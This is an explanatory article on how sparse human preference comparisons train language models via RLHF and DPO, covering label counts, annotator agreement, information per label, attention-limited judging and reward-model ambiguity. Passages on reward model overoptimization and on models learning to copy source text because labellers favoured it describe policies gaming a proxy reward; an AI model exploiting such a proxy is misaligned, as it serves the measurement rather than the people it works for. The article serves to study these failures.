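# Sparse human feedback in preference fine-tuning: what few comparisons can teach a language model

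## How human comparisons become a training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. This gives the model wide knowledge but does not teach it which of its possible replies a person would want. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Comparisons suit tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot easily produce one or define it by a rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also found that people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. But human judgements take time and money, so developers have few of them compared with the range of behaviour they want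 to shape.

The standard way to train a language model on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model predicts people would choose.

### From one choice to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date, a bicycle ride to the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another model's summary mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. If a labeller prefers the second summary, the comparison is stored as a single record containing the post, the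 preferred summary and the rejected one. The record doesn't include a score, a reason for the choice or marks on particular phrases.

To learn from this record, developers need an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in this form:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad r_i = r^*(x,y_i)$$

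Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers the first. The hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ is a number for how good a response is, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its values for the two responses. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons that rank the responses therefore cannot show whether any of them is good.

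Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers train a reward model, $r_\phi$, to stand in for it. They usually start from a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs one number. The symbol $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters, and training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of $N$ labelled comparisons, $y_w$ is the preferred response, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. If the reward model gives the two beach summaries the same score, the loss on that record is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so adjusting them for this post also changes the scores of summaries that no person has read. This sharing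 produces all the useful generalisation and many of the errors.

Next comes the policy, the language model under training, viewed as a rule for producing responses. Developers look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

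$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts, which need no labels, and the policy's responses to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from that reference by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

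The policy writes a new summary, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts a KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, from the score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million such episodes using reward models trained on 5,000 human choices for one kind of task and 60,000 for another. They write that the penalty preserves variety in the output and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, where people judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

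Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference probabilities and raises or lowers each one according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

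$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share it, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

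This is the reward model's loss with $h_\theta$, a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities, in place of the reward model's score. Training raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the reference and lowers that of the rejected one, making the largest adjustments where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty still enters implicitly through the reference model.

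In RLHF, the reward model can score new responses to prompts that nobody has judged, while the basic DPO loss is computed only on the labelled pairs. In both methods, everything the policy learns about human preferences at this stage comes from the same limited set of comparisons.

### Three kinds of sparsity

Human feedback can be sparse in three separate ways, and more labels will not necessarily fix all of them.

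The most obvious shortage is of labels, which are far fewer than the possible prompts and responses. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations of a single prompt. Nearly all are gibberish, but even the sensible ones vastly outnumber 5,000 judgements. Many prompts also go unjudged. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts and 64,832 comparisons, so nearly half the posts would have had no judgement even if every comparison had covered a different post. In the reinforcement learning stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

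A label is also sparse because it gives one verdict on a whole response, however many claims, steps or sentences the response contains. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on a family of chat models, lists the average response length in several preference datasets, from 35 tokens in OpenAI's summarization data to 240 in data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Meta's own responses average 234 tokens, so a labeller comparing two of average length makes one judgement about nearly 470 tokens. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues likewise scored only the complete summary, not the intermediate steps.

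Finally, even a very large dataset may contain few labels from any given person, because a small workforce often produces most of it. InstructGPT drew on about 40 contractors. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data for their work at Anthropic. Such a dataset contains a good deal of information about those workers and little about any particular user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors judged responses to prompts written mostly by customers, and could misread what the customers had wanted.

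A developer can reduce one of these shortages while another gets worse. Meta collected about 22 times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues did, but the responses in each comparison were nearly seven times as long.

### Label counts from 2017 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs rather than language models, and asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Stiennon and colleagues then focused on summaries, using larger models and supervising the labellers more closely. The two 2022 projects moved from single tasks to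 general assistants, and by 2023 Meta was collecting comparisons in weekly batches.

| Work | What people judged | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Pairs of short video clips | 700 per robotics task; 5,500 per Atari game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | The best of four texts | 5,000 for style; 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 |
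| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings of four to nine responses | Rankings on 33,000 prompts |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Pairs of chat responses | About 162,000 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Pairs of chat responses | 1,418,091 |

These figures are in different units. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the InstructGPT rankings imply between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. That range overstates the evidence, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The Anthropic total combines three collections: 86,000 comparisons from an initial model, 54,000 from a model that picked its best response out of several, and 22,000 from models already trained with RLHF. Papers also report different counts for the same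 data. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons for OpenAI's summarization data, well over twice the number in the original paper.

### Why careful judgements cost more

Labels were cheap in early work by Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors took three to five seconds per answer. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips. For longer clips, judging time rose roughly in proportion to length.

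Comparing text takes longer. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeller hours, although each summary had fewer than 48 tokens. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison. Labellers presumably spent much of that time reading the post, which averaged 336 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four responses at a time so that they could read the prompt once and judge several options. This saves less time when the responses are long, since people have to read each one.

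Comparisons are also harder when labellers must check a response's claims as well as read it. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. In the 2019 summarization work, some labellers treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labellers preferred text copied wholesale from the source, so the models learned to copy.

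Judging a long proof or a medical answer carefully means verifying it, which takes time and is beyond most people's ability. Each label therefore takes more hours, and each hour costs more. Better models make this worse because judges must draw finer distinctions between responses. Bai and colleagues expected the best responses to become harder to pick out as overall quality improved.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

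Research on scarce feedback needs even more labels than ordinary training, because an experimenter has to train many reward models on datasets of different sizes and then measure the true quality of every resulting policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered this too expensive to do with people. The differences of interest are often small, so estimating them accurately takes many judgements.

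"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, whose score counts as true quality in the experiment. This model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Comparing the two scores reveals overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

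Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still use this method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Buying that many careful human judgements for one experiment would be hard to justify.

However, a simulation with a gold model can't be used to test whether the labels capture what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. A human labeller may choose a response that only appears to meet the request. This error cannot occur in the simulation because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

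Simulated labels are also tidier than human ones. In the work of Gao and colleagues, they never contradict the gold score. Aouad and colleagues ran a second version with random errors drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula. These errors make the labels more realistic, but reward models normally assume the same formula. It does not reproduce judges who apply different standards, get tired or rely on shortcuts such as looking for copied sentences. Gao and colleagues also raise the concern that reward models correlate with one another. A proxy may imitate another language model more easily than it imitates a person.

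Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with human and simulated labels, which is a rare direct comparison. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated set that was 40% smaller. People did better than the simulation on one robot task, however, apparently because their instructions told them to favour a robot that stood upright. People were judging two-second clips, and the gap could be larger for long text. Gold-model experiments are therefore better evidence about which method uses labels more efficiently than about how many human labels a developer needs.

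Bai and colleagues tried a check that uses only human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one model and scored it with the other. This catches errors peculiar to one half of the data but misses errors common to both. For example, if workers favoured responses with broken links throughout the dataset, both models would tend to reward those responses.

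## How much one comparison reveals

A preference label has two possible values, so it supplies at most one bit of information, which is what a person learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. At one bit each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* would hold about 177 kilobytes, far less than a typical phone photograph. A ranking supplies fewer bits than the number of pairs it contains. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so ranking them supplies at most 4.6 bits, although they form six pairs. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs and supplies at most 18.5 bits.

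A few bits can still be useful because the model doesn't have to learn to write from the labels. Ten bits can single out one of 1,024 options, which is a lot if the pretrained model can already produce all of them.

A label supplies less than one bit if developers could have predicted it better than chance. If a reward model correctly gives one response a 90% chance of winning, even a flawless judge's choice adds only 0.47 bits on average. Judges' mistakes lower the figure further. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, treat each choice as a person's true preference sent through a noisy channel, so the recorded choice sometimes differs from the preference. They prove that $K$ comparisons can reduce uncertainty about a person's preferences by at most $K$ times the channel's capacity, even if the questioner uses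 all the earlier answers to choose each question.

If a judge picks the better response with probability $q$, whichever response that is, the capacity in bits is

$$C(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A judge who is always right supplies one bit per label. A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, and a judge who guesses supplies none.

### How often judges agree

Most preference comparisons have no answer key, so researchers usually measure how often two judges choose the same response. Random guessing between two options would give 50%. Labellers working for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 72% of the summary pairs in the training data, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a subset of the pairs. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.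 When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had missed, but it may also have led some to defer to a colleague.

Later projects found similar rates of agreement. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. They agreed more often on reports about law than on reports about the arts.

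Figures from studies that allow ties are harder to compare. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, gave three PhD students 300 pairs of Chinese responses and a tie option, and any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. Among the five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were between one annotator who chose a tie and another who picked a response. When both picked a response, agreement was high. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which annotators used a five-point scale. The two experts assigned to each comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. The same rate would be worse with only two options, because five options give people more ways to differ.

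People also disagree with themselves. In the study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the responses answered the participants' own queries, so differences in taste between people can't explain the changes.

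*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote detailed reasons for preferring a response they had turned down. They had made their original choices before the swap, so the 91% doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, but it suggests that many choices rest on impressions people cannot reconstruct a moment later. Participants also matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time, below the 63% agreement between researchers and workers in the original project.

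### Converting agreement into bits

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but a simple model connects them. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that two judges each find it with probability $q$, making their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

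For an agreement rate of 73%, $q$ is about 0.84, and the capacity formula gives 0.36 bits per label. A dataset of 30,000 such labels therefore carries about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. An uncompressed text file of that size would hold a little over 200 words.

| Source | Judges compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers outside the training group | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |
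| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Training labellers | 72% | 83% | 0.35 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts | 71.4% | 83% | 0.34 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days apart | 68.0% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Wu | New annotators and existing labels | 56.1% | 67% | 0.09 |

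The last two columns apply the simple model to each agreement rate. Information falls faster than agreement does. For example, a drop in agreement from 77% to 56% removes about four-fifths of the information.

One result from Stiennon and colleagues partly tests the assumption that errors are independent. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched them 77% of the time. With independent errors, the model predicts about 78% for the majority, so it fits these data well. But this test, like the split-data test by Bai and colleagues, misses errors that everyone shares. Such errors would make the table overstate how much the labels reveal about quality.

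The same model helps explain why the summarization project usually collected only one label per pair. If each label is 84% accurate, three labels on one pair provide about 0.71 bits of information about which response is better, while three labels on three unrelated pairs provide 1.09 bits in total. Repeated labels provide less because they partly duplicate one another, although they are still useful for measuring how reliable the judges are.

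Real errors are also unlikely to be equally common on every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a reversed label depend on the content of the two responses and how they relate. Under the simple model, the range reported by Stiennon and colleagues implies that a label carries about 0.23 bits at 65% agreement and 0.59 bits at 85%. Two datasets of the same size can therefore contain very different amounts of information.

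The assumption that each comparison has one right answer may also be wrong. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Experts and crowdworkers may apply different standards, so some of the apparent noise may be real disagreement. The 9.2% figure is only weak evidence of this, because independent errors alone would produce about 7% if every judge were 84% accurate. The two percentages are also only roughly comparable, because MultiPref allowed ties.

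### Why near-ties look most informative

So far the question has been which of two responses is better. A reward model must also estimate by how much. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two rewards and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers the first response. Record the label as $c=1$ if the judge does so and $c=0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

$$\ell(\Delta) = c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)$$

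The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, so differentiating with respect to the gap leaves $c-p$, the difference between the actual label and the predicted probability. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a quantity, is the average square of this derivative:

$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(c-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison carries $p(1-p)$ units of Fisher information about the reward gap between two responses, where $p$ is the probability that a judge chooses the better one. This information peaks at 0.25, when the judge is equally likely to choose either response. With $n$ labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, so one hundred labels on an evenly matched pair estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.2. If the true gap is 4, judges choose the better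 response 98% of the time, and the same precision requires about 1,400 labels. Almost all labels would favor the better response whether the gap was 4 or 5, so they do little to distinguish the two. For this reason, active selection methods often look for near-ties.

The capacity formula gives a different result because it assumes a different source of randomness. In that formula, a judge who is right half the time cannot find the right answer and is guessing, so the judgments supply no information. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 50–50 split is evidence that the two responses are about equally good, which is useful to know.

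Wu found that close pairs strongly influence a reward model. In a small reward model, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins produced a preference flip rate of 40%, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest margins. This influence has a drawback, because people are also least consistent on close pairs, as the 58.6% repeat rate for "slightly better" choices suggests. Even so, these labels may be worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

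### Close calls and hidden differences

An even split may also occur because judges overlook a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of this problem from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the value of further information against the effort of getting it. The probability that a judge prefers the first response becomes

$$p = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta)$$

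Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap that the judge would recognise after considering all the relevant information. The attention multiplier $\beta$ scales how much of that gap affects the choice and can vary between pairs. The default $\eta$ represents habits unrelated to the gap, such as favouring the first response. Xing derives a similar formula for an idealised judge and adopts this one as a working assumption.

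Suppose two answers about a medicine read equally well, but one recommends a dangerous dose. The gap is large, say 4, but few judges check the dose, so $\beta$ is only 0.05. With no default tendency, 55% of judges choose the safe answer. If two answers instead differ only in a slightly clumsy phrase that everyone notices, the gap is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1, and again 55% choose the better answer.

In Xing's terms, the pair with the clumsy phrase is hard because the answers are close, while the pair with the dangerous dose is hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley–Terry reward model assigns both pairs a gap of 0.2. That gap is harmless for the clumsy phrase, but for the dose it trains the policy to treat a dangerous answer as nearly as good as a safe one. Collecting another 10,000 labels of the same kind would only confirm the 55%.

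Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any choice probabilities and any proposed rewards, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the probabilities exactly. A larger reward model cannot resolve it, because the labels do not contain the missing information. Developers would need either a justified assumption about attention or another measurement, such as response times or gaze.

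Jha's analysis of MultiPref offers weak evidence that close calls don't fully explain why experts and crowdworkers disagree. Their majority labels differed on 48% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51% of those between the most unequal. If they disagreed mainly on close calls, the second figure should be lower. Hidden differences or different standards could produce this pattern. The quality gap between two models is also only a rough guide to the gap between two particular responses.

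### How low attention multiplies the labels needed

Attention has a disproportionate effect on information. When the gap changes by a small amount, the log odds of the choice change by $\beta$ times that amount. Fisher information squares this sensitivity, so for known $\beta$ and $\eta$ it becomes

$$I(\Delta) = \beta^2\,p(1-p) \le \frac{\beta^2}{4}$$

Reducing attention ($\beta$) to a fifth reduces the maximum information in a label to one twenty-fifth. Near an even split, 30,000 labels at $\beta = 0.2$ therefore carry about as much information as 1,200 labels at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ and with no default tendency, each label is a coin flip, which is as unpredictable as a label can be but reveals nothing about the responses.

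Xing turns this into a minimum number of labels for a single pair. Suppose the gap is either $\delta$ or $-\delta$, and the task is to work out which response is better. The two possibilities make a judge choose the first response with probability $\sigma(\beta\delta)$ or $\sigma(-\beta\delta)$. The KL divergence between these two distributions measures how much evidence one label provides, and it is at most $(\beta\delta)^2/2$. Independent labels add their evidence, so $n$ labels provide at most $n(\beta\delta)^2/2$. To keep the chance of a wrong answer at or below $\alpha$, the total must reach at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2$. Rearranging gives

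$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

For a 5% chance of error ($\alpha = 0.05$), the numerator is 3.24. If $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the bound is $3.24/0.25$, so at least 13 labels are necessary. With the same $\delta$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the bound is $3.24/0.01$, or 324 labels.

The actual requirement is higher than these minimums. Under the same assumptions, the best procedure is to follow the majority of the labels. A normal approximation suggests that this takes about 40 labels at $\beta = 1$ and about 1,100 at $\beta = 0.2$. Developers rarely collect more than a few labels on any pair, so a reward model has to combine weak evidence from many related pairs.

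Xing also considers a learner that must identify the correct reward function from a finite set of candidates. The limit then depends on the total information across all the labels, and applies even if the learner chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. Choosing comparisons well can help, but it cannot make up for attention that stays low on every pair the learner might choose.

The value of $\beta$ in real preference data is hard to know because it can't be determined from the labels. Xing estimates it in a simpler setting, using an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true gap was known because the experimenters had set the angles. The slope relating choices to the gap ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. Information per choice near an even split is proportional to the square of the slope, so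 this sixfold difference means a 36-fold difference in information. The slope depends on eyesight and effort as well as attention, and judging angles is very different from judging answers. Still, the result shows that treating all judges as equally informative can be badly wrong.

Developers may be able to influence how people judge. In experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short journeys by a simulated vehicle that gained and lost points. Some saw calculations of how well each journey met a given standard, and others were trained to apply it. Both groups' choices followed the standard closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a less consistent effect. When trained participants moved to a new task, their choices no longer followed one of the standards, perhaps because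 applying it was tiring. The researchers did not measure $\beta$ or use language model responses, so the size of any benefit for text comparisons is uncertain.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

If attention were the same on every pair and judges had no default tendencies, low attention would shrink the fitted rewards without changing their order. Uneven attention can change the order. Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Judges have no default tendency, and developers sample each pair equally often. The table uses one version of this example.

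| Pair | True gap | Attention $\beta$ | Judges who choose the better item | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most judges prefer the better item, choosing A over B, A over C, and B over C. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gives B a reward of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, so it ranks B first even though A is the best item.

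In a Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The log odds in the three rows are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so A should lead C by 2.4, but judges' choices put that lead at only 0.4. No set of three scores can match all these choices, so the fit spreads the error among them. B gets a high score for its decisive win over C, while A gets little credit for beating C narrowly. A's margin over C is narrow because judges found the difference hard to see, but the reward model has no information about that difficulty.

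This result assumes unlimited data, so more labels would make the wrong ranking more certain. A developer could notice the problem by comparing the fitted predictions with the votes on each pair, but that requires many votes per pair, which ordinary preference datasets seldom have.

### The Chatbot Arena test

Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models and vote for the better one, has enough votes between whole models for such a check. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons, removed ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

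Xing then split the observed log odds into a part that a single set of scores could reproduce and a cyclic part that no set of scores could. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Some cyclic variation arises by chance in any finite set of votes, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and the probability of a share at least as large as the observed one was 0.008. The excess remained statistically significant when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair. Counting ties as half a win for each model weakened the result, raising the probability to 0.06.

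The departure from the Bradley–Terry model is small in practical terms. After an adjustment for sampling noise, using a single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote. However, these scores describe whole models averaged over many prompts. Averaging could hide larger departures on individual prompts, and a reward model has to judge responses to individual prompts.

Xing cautions that the test does not establish limited attention as the cause. The votes pool many users and prompts, and pooling groups with different preferences can create cycles even if every user pays full attention. The platform also chose which models to pair. The estimates by subject are only suggestive. Coding prompts had the highest cyclic share, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mathematics prompts showed no excess, although errors there can also be hard to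 spot.

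## What a reward model learns from few comparisons

A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of the responses a policy could write, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Even when every label is accurate, many different rewards can fit the data. Suppose that in every labelled pair of summaries, the preferred one is both more accurate and longer. A reward for accuracy, a reward for length, or any mixture of the two would fit every label. These rewards score a long, inaccurate summary differently, and the dataset has no comparison that shows which score is right.

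More data doesn't always help, because several reward functions can fit the same source of data even when the data are infinite (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). This is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour, as reward functions that differ only by a constant do, but not if one rewards length instead of accuracy.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same comparisons differ. They pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out pairs from the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward models' accuracies had a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining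 runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

These disagreements go beyond constant offsets, which would be harmless. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a foundation and learned from the same preference dataset. The difference between the rewards for accepted and rejected responses varied substantially from model to model, and a constant offset would have cancelled out of that difference.

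### How pretraining narrows the choice

A standard reward model converts the prompt and response into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, and its final layer computes a weighted sum of them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) work out how one training step on a labelled pair changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If only the final layer is trained, the change is

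$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the labelled pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the new response's representation aligns better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. Pretrained representations tend to encode meaning, so a label favouring one clear summary can raise the scores of other clear summaries that share few words with it. A few thousand labels can therefore teach the model something about millions of responses, although pretraining, rather than the labellers, determines which responses count as similar.

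Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining influences how a reward model judges new responses. Reward models built from the same pretraining run agreed more on these responses than models from different runs, even though the runs differed only in their initial parameters and sample of text. The difference did not disappear in larger models.

Pretraining can also affect which values a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the Gemma-based ones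 ranked words about relationships higher, while the Llama-based ones ranked words about individual achievement higher. The pretrained models' probabilities for these words showed the same split.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of preference data, and call the effect of pretraining "surprisingly durable". One-word answers are an unusual test, since people mostly compare longer responses. Pretraining probably matters most in cases like this, where the labels give little guidance, so its effect on ordinary responses could be smaller.

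### Explicit and implicit reward models

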